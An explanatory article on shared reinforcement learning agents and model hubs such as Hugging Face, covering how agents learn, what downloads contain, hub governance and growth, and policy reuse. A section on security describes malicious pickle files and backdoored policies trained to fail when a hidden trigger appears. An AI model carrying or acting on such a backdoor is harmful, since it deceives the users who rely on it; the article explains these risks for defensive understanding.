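# Shared pretrained models for reinforcement learning: how model hubs widened access and what they cost in security

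## What is shared when a trained agent is shared

A model hub is a collection of trained machine-learning models that anyone can download. Some of these models are reinforcement learning agents, programs that learned by trial and error to play a game, move a simulated robot or do some other task in which each decision affects the next. Downloading an agent is far quicker than training one, but it means running a stranger's files and leaving decisions to a program whose training the user never saw.

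A user who wants a program that plays Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, can download one from the hub run by the company Hugging Face. The developers of Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, published it there. Its page on the hub, *QRDQN Agent playing BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4*, gives one command to download the agent and another to run it, and the user does not need to know how either works.

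### How an agent learns

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course defines reinforcement learning as the study of agents and how they learn by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a physical machine. At every step it receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that rates the current state of the environment.

In Breakout, the observation is the screen. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, which documents the version of the game that researchers use, describes an image of 210 by 160 pixels and four actions (do nothing, fire, move right and move left). Destroying a brick earns points that depend on its colour, and the player has five lives. Nobody tells the agent what a ball is, or that the game serves one only after the player presses fire. An agent that keeps choosing to do nothing sees an idle screen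 and never earns a reward, so many developers wrap the game in code that presses fire for the agent.

The agent learns a policy, the function that turns an observation into an action. For noughts and crosses, a programmer could store the policy as a table with a row for each position. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that a table fails for pictures because there are far too many possible pictures to list. A neural network replaces the table. It has far fewer adjustable numbers, called weights, than there are possible pictures, and if training goes well, it also responds sensibly to pictures that weren't in its training.

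The Breakout agent uses a variant of deep Q-learning. Its network takes the last four frames as input, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The network estimates how much reward will follow each available action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

"How much reward will follow" needs a definition, because a policy that grabs the nearest brick and then loses the ball is a bad one. The usual measure is the discounted return. It adds up all the rewards of a game but shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

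R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the agent breaks a brick worth 1 point, then gets nothing, then breaks a brick worth 4, and the game stops there. With γ = 0.9 the return is 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 4) = 4.24, although the screen shows 5 points. Now suppose the policy manages this only half the time, and in the other half it misses the ball after the first brick and ends with a return of 1. Its expected return is 0.5 × 4.24 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.62. In symbols,

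J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy and E stands for the average over all the games that π might produce, each weighted by its probability. Training is a search for the policy with the highest J(π).

In practice γ is much closer to 1. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) mention 0.99 as the customary value in *Beyond The Rainbow* but use 0.997. A point scored 100 steps from now counts for 0.37 of a point under 0.99 and 0.74 under 0.997, so the two settings can favour different play.

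J(π) depends on the rewards chosen by whoever runs the training. The finished network contains only the resulting weights, so someone who downloads the agent cannot look up what the trainer rewarded.

### Why people would rather not train their own

A reinforcement learning agent has to generate its own training examples by acting, as Plaat points out, whereas a program that learns to tell cats from dogs starts with labelled pictures. At first the agent acts more or less at random and learns from whatever points it happens to score. The Breakout agent trained for 10 million steps, and according to the settings on its page, the share of random moves fell over the first 250,000.

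Training an agent used to be very expensive. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) calculated the computing time and hardware cost for Rainbow, a well-known 2018 agent that combined several improvements to deep Q-learning. Training it on one Atari game took about five days on a specialised graphics processor. The full test covered 57 games with five runs each, or roughly 34,200 processor hours, excluding the trial runs used to choose the settings. The processor cost around US$6,000, equal to about twenty months of the average minimum wage in South America.

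Those figures are out of date for Atari. Clark and colleagues trained agents on 200 million frames of a game in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC, compared with 35 hours for Rainbow. A hobbyist with a good machine can now train a Breakout agent overnight, so Breakout is not the strongest case for downloading a pretrained agent. The case is stronger for slower environments, because a better learning algorithm does not make the simulator run faster. Clark and colleagues ran 64 copies of an Atari game in parallel, but the memory and processor demands of modern Nintendo Wii games limited them to four.

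An agent's performance also depends on luck. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents on each of 59 simulated control tasks, with two standard algorithms. Within each set of 100, they changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs with the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) failed. The results formed two clusters, one near zero, and the usual summary of a mean plus or minus a standard deviation did not show the failures. Image classifiers that they trained 100 times varied far less, with the middle 90% of runs never spanning more than 5% of the scale. They also compared two agents of the deep Q-learning family on five Atari games and found large variation on some of the games.

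Somebody who trains only one agent, then, may get a poor one and be unable to tell whether the settings or the seed caused it. The remedy is to train several agents, but this multiplies the training cost, and researchers often don't do it. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 of them did not discuss multiple training runs. It recommends at least five runs.

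Besides saving processor hours, downloading an agent spares the user the risk of a bad training run, since the uploader presumably kept one that worked. The Breakout agent's page lists a mean reward of 387.40 ± 41.84. These figures describe how one trained policy performs from game to game. They don't show how many runs came out worse, or how well the same training setup would do with another seed.

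### What is in the download

The central item is the checkpoint, the saved file or files that hold the trained model. Stable Baselines3's *On saving and loading* sets out the library's format, a zip archive with several things inside. Between the archive and the files that usually sit beside it on a hub, a user receives:

- The weights of the policy network. These are the product of all the training, and to a human reader they are millions of meaningless decimals.
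- The state of the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights. Playing does not require it, but resuming training does.
- Settings, such as the learning rate, the exploration schedule and the kinds of observation and action the agent expects. Most are plain text. Objects too complicated for plain text go in as encoded Python objects.
- Normalisation statistics, for some agents. If the training code rescaled every observation by a running average and spread, the policy makes sense only with the same numbers at hand. The Breakout agent does without them; its page lists normalisation as switched off.
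- The version of the library and details of the system on which the agent trained.
- Sometimes program code, either as separate files or inside the encoded objects.

A shared agent may fail to run if the user's software versions differ from the ones it was made with. Simonini, who published another Breakout agent, tells users to install version 0.19 of Gym, the library that supplied the game. The example code also works around an error that appears when Python 3.7 opens a file saved with Python 3.8.

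The shared files do not include the game. The user gets Breakout separately, and it comes in several versions. The agent trained on BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4, in which every button press takes effect. In the newer ALE/Breakout-v5, the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, according to the Farama Foundation. The advertised score was measured on the older version, with specific wrapping code and four stacked frames. If any of these changes, even an intact agent that nobody has tampered with may play badly.

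The repository *dqn-BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4*, uploaded by a user called epsil, contains a 2.24 kB description, three small settings files, a 151-byte results file, a short video of the agent playing and a 27.2 MB zip file that holds the model. The readable text comes to about 4 kB, or one part in nearly 7,000. The page shows visitors the description, the score and the video, and they can run the agent with the usage commands without opening the archive. Most users probably stop at the description, though this is an inference from the layout and not a survey result.

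The uploader writes everything visible. Hugging Face marks the score of 387.40 as self-reported, and the data behind Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4* mark a score of 443.30 ± 72.00 as "verified: false". Uploaders can also make honest mistakes. Simonini's description lists six possible actions, while the Farama Foundation lists four.

The hub adds some labels of its own. It marks nsanghi's zip file in *dqn-atari-breakout-rlzoo-gpu* as "pickle" and notes "No problematic imports detected". Pickle is a Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file, and imports are the outside pieces of code that the file calls on. For qgallouedec's file in *ppo-BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4-975073247*, the hub lists five imports, including a policy class with a machine-generated name. A newcomer who only wants to watch an agent play Breakout has little chance of judging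 whether such an import is normal.

### Building on somebody else's agent

Besides watching a pretrained agent, some users fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. The optimiser state is shared with the weights for this reason. Stable Baselines3's *RL Baselines3 Zoo*, an older guide to the library's collection of trained agents, has a one-line example that loads a finished Breakout agent and trains it for another 5,000 steps. The agent in the running example was trained for 10 million steps, 2,000 times as many.

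A policy trained to play Breakout is no use for chess. Clark and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with language and image processing, where people routinely adapt one large model to many jobs, and write that agents "must be trained afresh for each environment". That is too strong as a general rule, since the guide's own example shows that training can resume from a saved agent.

A downstream user is a person or organisation that downloads a model and builds on it. The model supply chain is everything the result depends on. For the Breakout agent, the chain includes Stable-Baselines3 and its add-on package, the training framework that supplies the download command, the underlying neural network library, the game and its wrappers, the hub, and whoever trained and uploaded the weights. A company that fine-tunes the agent and passes it on becomes part of the chain too. Vyas, Hicks and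 Mavroudis (2024) explain in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* that small organisations lack the resources to train good policies, so many users rely on models from large organisations and inherit any defects in them, deliberate or accidental.

### Harmful code and harmful behaviour

A malicious download can hurt its user in two quite separate ways.

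Harmful code in the model's files attacks the user's computer. It runs when the user loads the model or soon after, with the same access to the machine as the user's own programs, so it could copy passwords or install other software. The attack works whether or not the agent can play Breakout.

Harmful behaviour comes from what the weights make the agent do, even though the files may contain only data and pose no danger to the computer. Vyas and colleagues built a Breakout agent that behaves this way. At regular intervals during training, they showed it a wall with one tile missing in a way that the game's rules make practically impossible, and they rewarded it for playing badly whenever the gap appeared. This is a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. The score on a hub page would not reveal it. In a second environment, a small maze with lava,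 they trained a normal agent and a backdoored one, and both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 games without the trigger.

The damage such a policy can do depends on what it controls. The Breakout agent can only press one of four buttons, so the worst outcome is a lost game. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a driving agent that a malicious insider has trained to ignore stop signs when a certain sticker is nearby. Harmful code is not limited by the agent's task, so an agent for an Atari game can carry it as well as a driving system can.

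Precautions against malicious code in a shared agent's file do little against a harmful policy, and vice versa. Opening the file on an isolated machine protects the user's passwords and documents but does not change the policy's weights. A user can learn something about the policy by watching it play a thousand games of Breakout, but not what the file did to the computer while loading. The two threats can also combine, because code that runs at loading time can alter the weights or the game.

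Harmful behaviour is the easier of the two to hide, because agents also play badly for many innocent reasons, such as an unlucky seed, a newer version of the game or a missing file of normalisation statistics. A user whose Breakout agent suddenly misses the ball would reasonably suspect all of these before the person who trained it.

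## How the hubs grew and who may publish on them

The hub's rules determine who could have trained and uploaded that Breakout agent. Some hubs carry only their owner's models, and others have staff review each submission. Hugging Face, by far the largest, lets anyone with an account publish.

### From a wiki page to a hosting platform

In 2017 the most popular source of pretrained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page named after Caffe, an early software framework for neural networks. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper on planting backdoors in image classifiers, counted 39 models there. Most recognised things in pictures, such as flowers, faces and types of car.

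The wiki held no models. An entry usually linked to a gist, a short text page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The gist gave the model's name, the web address of the weights and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The weights were often too large for GitHub, so they were stored on another server. Caffe came with a script that downloaded them and checked the hash.

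A user of the Caffe Model Zoo therefore trusted whoever had last edited the wiki, whoever owned the gist and whoever ran the server. The hash protected only against tampering on the server or in transit. Someone who edited the wiki to point to their own gist could supply a hash that matched their own file.

Many people didn't check the hash. Gu and colleagues found 22 gists that listed no hash at all. For one image model, Network in Network, the listed hash didn't match the file, probably because the author had replaced the weights and forgotten to update the page. That gist had 49 stars and 24 comments, and no comment mentioned the mismatch.

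Scripts converted Caffe's models to the formats of six other frameworks, including TensorFlow and Apple's CoreML, so a model from the wiki could reach people who had never used Caffe.

The projects that followed go by similar names but work differently:

- TensorFlow Model Garden is a code repository. It mainly offers programs that define and train models.
- ModelZoo.co is a catalogue of links. A visitor browses it by subject and gets the model from GitHub.
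- TensorFlow Hub is a collection with its own client library, a package that downloads a model and prepares it for use.
- PyTorch Hub is, for most users, a loading function. A programmer calls `torch.hub.load` with the name of a model and gets the model back.
- Hugging Face is a hosting platform. It keeps the files itself, in a repository for each model, along with the history of every change.

A hosting platform keeps a model's description, weights and version history together under one account, instead of spreading them across a wiki, a gist and a server. Every model therefore passes from uploader to user through one company's computers.

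### Eight hubs in 2022

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) give the fullest comparison of the hubs in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model Supply Chain*. They searched Google for "machine learning model hub" and "deep learning model hub" and kept the eight hubs that had a website and accessible documentation. They then recorded what each hub held and who could add to it.

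| Hub | Who may publish | Models | Datasets | Lists reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone (open) | 60,904 | 7,759 | Yes |
| TensorFlow Hub | Restricted (gated) | 1,273 | 87 | No |
| Model Zoo (ModelZoo.co) | Restricted (gated) | 1,211 | 0 | Yes |
| PyTorch Hub | Restricted (gated) | 48 | 0 | No |
| ONNX Model Zoo | Restricted (gated) | 11 | 0 | No |
| Modelhub | Restricted (gated) | 6 | 0 | No |
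| NVIDIA NGC | Owner only (commercial) | 450 | 1 | No |
| MATLAB Model Hub | Owner only (commercial) | 60 | 0 | No |

In 2022, the eight hubs held 63,963 models in total. About 95% were already on Hugging Face, so a study of the hubs was largely a study of that site.

Only two of the eight hubs, Hugging Face and ModelZoo.co, had a category for reinforcement learning. On Hugging Face it made up about 1% of the models, or roughly 600 agents. In the same sentence as the 1%, Jiang and colleagues put computer vision at 53% of the hub, yet they also counted 9,734 models for classifying text and only 840 for classifying images. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the 53% may belong to language models. A mislabelled category would not change the figure for reinforcement learning, but it is a reason to read "about 1%" only as "very few".

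The search terms also affected the list. It omits two collections called zoos, the Caffe Model Zoo and the main collection of agents for Stable-Baselines3, the library used for the Breakout agent. In 2022, people looking for a trained agent had a few more places to find one than the table shows.

### Open, gated and commercial hubs

Jiang and colleagues divide the hubs by who may contribute. On an open hub, anyone can publish, and nobody reviews the uploader or the model beforehand, though the hub may stop users from changing one another's models. On a gated hub, anyone may submit a model, but staff check the model, not the submitter, against the hub's criteria before it appears. A commercial hub takes models only from its owner's staff.

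TensorFlow Hub required contributors to write new documentation and get approval before releasing an update. On Hugging Face, an owner can change a model at any time, and each change becomes a new version with its own identifier. A user who wants an earlier version has to request it by its identifier.

Jiang and colleagues compare model hubs to phone app stores, where Apple's is gated and Android's is open. Gating lowers the risk of a malicious change but also limits how many people can contribute. They also argue that open contribution gives a hub more models and more tasks. Their table supports only the claim about models, since Hugging Face had far more models than any other hub but listed 28 tasks to TensorFlow Hub's 39.

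The larger difficulty is that Hugging Face was the only open hub they found. Its size might come from its openness, or from its software, its timing or its popularity with people who work on language, and one example can't show which. Openness is probably part of the explanation, because the gap is so large and a gated hub can grow only as fast as its staff can review submissions.

Although anyone may publish on Hugging Face, Jiang and colleagues found that a small number of people could alter a disproportionate share of its models, in some cases hundreds. They went through the change histories of all the models on the hub and counted how many repositories each contributor could alter. Whoever took over one of those accounts could change every model it had access to.

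An organisation on Hugging Face could make a member a reader, a writer or an administrator. In 2022, that role applied to every repository the organisation owned, so a writer who joined to maintain one Breakout agent could also change all the organisation's other agents.

### The reinforcement learning zoos

The search missed the RL Baselines3 Zoo collection. Its recommended citation credits Antonin Raffin and gives the year 2020, and it succeeded an earlier zoo made for the predecessor of the Stable Baselines3 library. The Stable Baselines3 documentation calls it a training framework, and it does contain scripts for training, testing and filming agents, along with settings that work for common environments. It also contains agents trained with those settings.

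People often shorten the name RL Baselines3 Zoo to "RL Zoo", which causes confusion with RLzoo, a separate library built on the deep learning toolkit TensorLayer. The Python package for the Stable-Baselines3 project is `rl_zoo3`, and that name is the safest thing to check before following a tutorial.

The project's current package page, at version 2.9.2, advertises more than 200 trained agents in 22 groups of environments. The environments include Atari games, a cart that balances a pole, simulated walking robots and a robot arm that picks things up. The Atari game Breakout has four agents, each trained with a different algorithm. The collection also has gaps, which the developers ask volunteers to fill. For example, no algorithm has a finished agent for Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot.

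The Stable Baselines3 developers warn that the scores are not a proper benchmark, since each comes from only one training run. They publish the agents and their scores to show roughly how well an algorithm can do, to catch bugs and to give people agents to use. One good run is enough for someone who just wants a working Breakout player, but it is poor evidence for choosing between algorithms because results vary so much with the random seed.

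Installing the package does not download the agents. The package file is 83.2 kB, a small fraction of the size of one Breakout agent. A user can get the whole collection by copying the project's GitHub repository and a linked repository that holds the agents, or download agents one at a time from Hugging Face, where the developers publish under the account name sb3.

Contributors who want to add an agent to the official collection send the developers a pull request (a proposed change to the project) with the agent's settings and score. The developers can accept or refuse it. The official collection is therefore gated, in Jiang and colleagues' terms, even though it sits on an open hub. The same software also lets users publish agents under their own names without going through the developers.

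### Publishing and downloading an agent

To share a Breakout agent trained at home, a user needs a Hugging Face account and one command, `push_to_hub`. In the command, the user specifies the algorithm, the environment, a name for the new repository, the account that will own it, and the folder where the agent is saved.

According to Hugging Face's guide to the zoo, the program then saves the model and runs it to get an evaluation score. It writes a model card, the description at the top of the page, which includes the training configuration. It also records a replay video of the agent and uploads everything as a repository. Tags help other people find the agent by searching.

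This command is convenient because even an uploader who has never written documentation gets a tidy page, a score and a video. It probably explains why so many agent pages look alike. The files in epsil's repository are just the ones the command produces.

But the tidiness doesn't show that the uploader was careful or honest. The command runs on the uploader's own computer, and no one at Hugging Face has to approve the result, so a dishonest user can change the score before publishing it. Even an accurate score and a genuine video would not reveal a backdoor.

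Downloading works the same way in reverse. The command `load_from_hub` takes the algorithm, the environment, a destination folder and the name of an account.

The account name in the download command determines whose agent the user gets. The guide's download example uses the developers' account, sb3. Its upload example publishes an agent for the same game with the same algorithm under ThomasSimonini. The command for downloading the official agent is almost identical to the one for downloading a stranger's, and either agent is saved in the folder the user chose and starts in the same way. Anyone copying a command from a forum post can check the account name before running it.

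### From 60,904 models to 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher known as Root0ne scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face for malicious files. There were 3,273,389 of them, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, a report for the technology news site Paktechstan. Compared with the 2022 count, that is

3,273,389 ÷ 60,904 ≈ 53.7 times as many.

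Jiang and colleagues presented their paper in November 2022. If their count dates from about then, the hub grew by an average factor of 53.7^(1/4) ≈ 2.7 a year over four years, doubling roughly every eight months. If they counted half a year earlier, it grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year and doubled about every nine months.

The growth was not steady, however. Socket, a company that sells software security tools, reported over 2 million models for 2025. The November 2026 count, taken 11 to 23 months later, is at most 64% higher. Even if all of that increase happened in 11 months, the yearly growth factor would be only about 1.7. Most of the proportional growth came before 2025, though the hub still adds a great many models. Averaged over the four years, people published more than 2,000 new repositories a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them all would take nearly 70 people working eight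 hours every day.

Several repositories can hold the same model. Root0ne's scan found three identical copies of one model under a single account, and much of the total is probably copies, conversions and abandoned experiments. The earlier count has the same problem, so comparing the two still gives some idea of the pace of uploading, but less of how much choice a user has.

It is even less informative about reinforcement learning. If agents still made up 1% of Hugging Face, a rough share measured four years earlier, there would be about 33,000 of them, but the real number could be much higher or lower. Agents take up little storage. The scan covered 226,310 repositories in GGUF, a file format that people use mostly to run language models on their own computers, and these held 2.56 petabytes of weights. The average repository held 11.3 GB, more than 400 times the size of epsil's Breakout archive.

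Use has grown along with the number of models. Jiang and colleagues found in 2022 that people downloaded the top models on Hugging Face about as often as the top packages on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python code. By September 2026 the hub had more than 18 million users, and more than 200,000 companies used it, according to NVIDIA's announcement that it was buying Hugging Face.

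### Who owns the largest hub

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy the company for US$12.93 billion. When the sale became public, Thomas Wolf, one of the founders, recalled "a tiny team of scrappy underdogs", as quoted in Fortune's *It’s official* (2026).

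NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face still needed clearance from regulators on 4 December 2026, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Until the purchase closes, NVIDIA is only an investor in the hub.

NVIDIA has promised that Hugging Face will remain an open platform, continue to host models "from every model builder", and not require NVIDIA chips. If the company keeps this promise, a hobbyist with a Breakout agent will notice no difference. But the promise comes from a company announcement, and a hub's owner can change the rules on who may publish.

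NVIDIA also supplies models, and describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. It already runs its own hub, NGC, which Jiang and colleagues classed as commercial because outsiders cannot contribute to it. After the purchase, NVIDIA would control both the largest open hub and the largest commercial hub in their table.

United States Department of Justice officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are a routine part of reviewing a merger and may not lead to any action.

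## How much a downloaded agent saves, and for whom

People who publish models often claim that sharing them democratises AI. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of the word: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over how it is governed. These goals sometimes conflict.

A downloaded Breakout agent lets people who have never trained a neural network run one. It also opens up development to some extent, because users can train the agent further or build on it. It does little to spread profits more widely. The user saves the cost of training, but uploading an agent doesn't entitle anyone to a share of what NVIDIA agreed to pay for Hugging Face. Downloading an agent also doesn't give anyone a say in who owns the hub or what its rules are.

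The claim that hubs democratise machine learning depends mostly on whether they help more people use and develop it. How much a download helps with either depends on what the user would otherwise have had to spend.

### Training a Breakout agent or downloading one

SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark*, a 2026 log of training runs with an open-source reinforcement learning library, reports that training on one game for 10 million frames takes 2 to 3 hours on an L4 or A10G, two graphics processors that cloud companies rent out. Breakout agents trained with the PPO algorithm averaged 326.47 points across four runs with different random seeds. SLM Lab advises against training without a graphics processor because it would take impractically long.

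Those hours produce a good agent only if the user already knows the right settings. *SLM-Lab Benchmarks*, an earlier edition of the log, compares three values of λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the rewards it received versus its own estimates of future reward. The default of 0.95 gave a score of 191, while 0.85 gave 292 and 0.70 gave 327. SLM Lab suggests about 16 trials for a search over three or four settings at once.

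| Route to a Breakout agent | Time on a cloud graphics processor | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the default λ | 2–3 hours | 191 |
| Train with each of the three values of λ | 6–9 hours | 327 for the best |
| Search over three or four settings in 16 trials | 32–48 hours at most | Unknown in advance |
| Download | None | Depends on the uploader's agent |

The longer times are multiples of the 2 to 3 hours, but a real search would take less than 48 hours because the software stops unpromising trials early.

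Downloading epsil's 27.2 MB archive takes about 4 seconds on a connection of 50 megabits per second. Stable Baselines3 has a one-line command that runs a trained Breakout agent for 5,000 steps, which would take about 4 or 5 seconds at the speed of SLM Lab's training run. A test a hundred times longer would take 6 to 9 minutes. A laptop would be slower, but it wouldn't have to do any training. Installing the right software versions will probably take longer than the download and the test together.

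Downloading a Breakout agent saves someone who can rent a graphics processor an evening and probably a few dollars. It saves more if they would otherwise have had to search for good training settings. For someone with only an old laptop, downloading may be the only practical way to get an agent.

SLM Lab's score of 326 is not directly comparable with the scores on most Hugging Face pages because it comes from the newer version of the game, on which, according to SLM Lab, scores should be 10–40% lower than on the old one. Weights & Biases' *Open RL Benchmark* treats a return of 400 as decent on the old version. That would be equivalent to 240 to 360 on the newer one, so 326 is a respectable result.

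### Four ways to reuse a policy

The simplest way to use a downloaded agent is to run its policy unchanged. This suits someone giving a demonstration, or a programmer who wants to check that a game works properly before training an agent on it.

Fine-tuning, perhaps with different rewards, normally keeps the network's original design, so a small network stays small.

In distillation, a second network, the student, learns to choose the same actions as the downloaded policy. The student can be smaller or have a completely different design, and once trained it can run without the original.

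A downloaded policy can also help train another agent. It might play the opening of a game and hand over to the learner from a promising position, or serve as the opponent in a two-player game. A novice chess agent learns little from an opponent that moves at random, so a competent one is valuable. But the learner's behavior then depends partly on a stranger's policy, and an attacker can exploit that dependence.

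### The case for starting from earlier training

Large laboratories routinely reuse their own agents. OpenAI trained its agent for the video game Dota 2 over 10 months, and when it changed the agent's design, it converted the trained network into a larger one instead of starting again. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that the whole field should work like this, with researchers publishing their trained agents for others to build on.

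By one estimate, replicating AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft at grandmaster level, would cost several million dollars. Few universities could pay for that, but many could afford to improve a published agent.

The first experiment fine-tuned a deep Q-learning agent that had trained for 200 million frames on each of ten Atari games, including Breakout, until its scores had nearly stopped rising. More training at the same learning rate did not help. With a lower rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, 1 million extra frames raised the typical score by 50%. With changes to the optimiser and the way the agent counted future rewards as well, 20 million frames brought it level with an agent trained from scratch for 400 million. The fine-tuning took a few hours on one graphics processor, while training from scratch took about a week.

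This comparison leaves out the first 200 million frames, which someone had already used to train the agent. With them included, the total is 220 million frames against 400 million, a saving of 45%. The person who downloads the agent saves 95%. As more people start from the same agent, each person's share of those first 200 million frames shrinks.

Fine-tuning could not take the agent much further, because the old network's design limited it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore developed QDagger, a method for passing a policy to a student of a different design:

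1. The student trains on recorded play from the teacher.
2. It then plays for itself, and in each position the method compares its preferences with the teacher's.
3. The teacher's influence gradually fades to nothing, and the student continues with ordinary Q-learning.

Throughout, training tries to make the following quantity small:

L = L_Q + w × E[−Σ π_T(a|s) log π(a|s)]

L_Q, the usual Q-learning error, measures the gap between the total reward the student predicted and the reward it received plus the future reward it estimated. The second term measures how far the student's action probabilities, π, differ from the teacher's, π_T. The sum covers every action a in position s, E is the average over positions, and w is the weight on the teacher's advice.

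Suppose the teacher moves the paddle left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. A student that gives each move a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of −(0.8 × ln 0.5 + 0.2 × ln 0.5) = 0.69. If it copies the teacher's probabilities exactly, the penalty falls to 0.50, the lowest possible value. As w shrinks, disagreement is penalized less, and the student can depart from the teacher wherever a different move works better.

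Agarwal and colleagues tested this on the same ten games. Each teacher had trained for 400 million frames, which took seven days, and each student trained for only 10 million. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, students trained from scratch scored about 0.39. QDagger's students beat their teachers in 75% of the 30 runs. Five existing methods failed to beat the teacher in the same time, and with some of them the student's play collapsed as the teacher's influence declined.

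The advantage did not always last. On a task where a simulated human figure has to run, the student with a teacher was ahead for the first 10 million steps, but a student without one eventually did just as well. The teacher saved 10 to 12 hours of graphics processor time.

An agent called Perciatelli steers stratospheric balloons in a simulator by moving them up or down into different winds. It had trained for 40 days on many machines at once. Agarwal and colleagues trained their own agents for 10 to 12 hours each on a single cloud unit of Google's AI chips. None of the agents that started from scratch matched Perciatelli. With Perciatelli as a teacher, one student matched it and another did better, and fine-tuning Perciatelli itself gave the best result. Each agent was run only twice, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, reusing Perciatelli let a team with half a day of computing time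 improve on an agent it could not have trained from scratch.

The Atari argument has weakened more than the balloon argument, because SLM Lab can now train a respectable Breakout agent from scratch in 2 to 3 hours. But SLM Lab uses a different algorithm and far fewer frames, so its result is not directly comparable to the one behind the Atari argument.

A teacher's score also doesn't fully predict how good its students will be. Two teachers with similar scores produced students of different quality, presumably because the teachers played differently. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reuse can pass on bias and other undesirable traits, so a student might pick up its teacher's bad habits even though the two share no weights.

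Another objection is that research built on a downloaded agent is hard to reproduce from scratch, since a sceptic would have to repeat the teacher's training too. Agarwal and colleagues reply that researchers in language and vision have the same problem and build on pretrained models anyway. This is a fair defence, but the practice makes everyone more dependent on the original upload. Agarwal and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the teacher's recorded play along with its checkpoint. Epsil's Breakout repository has no such recording, so anyone trying QDagger would first have to run the agent and record its play.

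### Why policies transfer less easily than language models

A language model takes in text and produces text, whatever the task. The standard way to reuse an image model is to keep the layers that pick out visual features and train a new output layer, as Jiang and colleagues describe in their 2022 comparison of hubs.

Policies have no common format for inputs and outputs. SLM Lab's Breakout network takes four frames of 84 by 84 pixels and chooses among four actions, but other Atari games have as many as 18. Simulated robots differ even more. The Hopper, a one-legged robot, supplies 11 numbers at each step and takes 3 motor commands, while the Humanoid supplies 348 numbers and takes 17 commands. A Hopper policy has no inputs for the other 337 numbers, and fine-tuning its existing weights can't add any.

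The training algorithm also matters. *TorchRL* (Bou, Bettini and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library for reinforcement learning, notes that a network's inputs and outputs can vary with both the environment and the algorithm. A deep Q-learning network produces reward estimates, while a PPO network produces a probability for each action, so code written for one may not work with the other even when both play the same game.

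Reusing Perciatelli avoided most of these problems, since reuse is easiest when the old task includes the new one. The new task used the same kind of balloon and the same three actions, and Agarwal and colleagues believe fine-tuning worked so well because Perciatelli had already trained on a wider geographical region.

Shared robot policies are more flexible. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, publishes a family of them in a repository called openpi, and Hugging Face distributes others through its LeRobot library. Some of these networks take camera images and a written instruction as input, and users can fine-tune them for different robot arms. This flexibility helps robot owners. However, the networks learn mainly by imitating movements recorded while people guide a robot through a task, so their flexibility is weak evidence that policies trained by trial and error transfer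 well.

### How engineers choose a model

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 engineers who had published models on Hugging Face. The engineers described similar processes, in which they decided whether a pretrained model suited the job, picked candidates, fine-tuned and tested them, and then deployed one. Three said they reused models because they lacked the computing resources to train their own.

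Almost all of the engineers valued a model's popularity. One thought that a model with many downloads was a good place to start, and another took popularity as a sign of quality and maintenance. Many also preferred models from large technology companies. These shortcuts are sensible, but a model may have many downloads because other people also chose it for its popularity. The ninth most downloaded model on the hub had 6.9 million downloads a month and no description.

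Ten of the 12 interviewees complained of missing information, and nine had found that a model's real performance often differed from the published figures. Only three mentioned security or privacy. All 12 worked with language or images, so the interviews don't show how people choose reinforcement learning agents. An agent's page at least tends to include a score and a video.

One engineer pointed out that many teams cannot run the largest models even after downloading them. A free download does not help those teams much. Small game-playing agents are easier to run because they fit on almost any computer.

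### How often published scores hold up

In a 2022 study, Jiang and colleagues tried to check the scores of 239 models on Hugging Face. Only 148 had a claim that they could test, and 136 of those were models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Only 12 of the 79 image models had one. They could not reproduce the scores of "a large number" of the models they tested, but they do not give an overall failure rate. For some models, including ones from major companies such as Meta, accuracy differed from the claimed figure by more than 5%.

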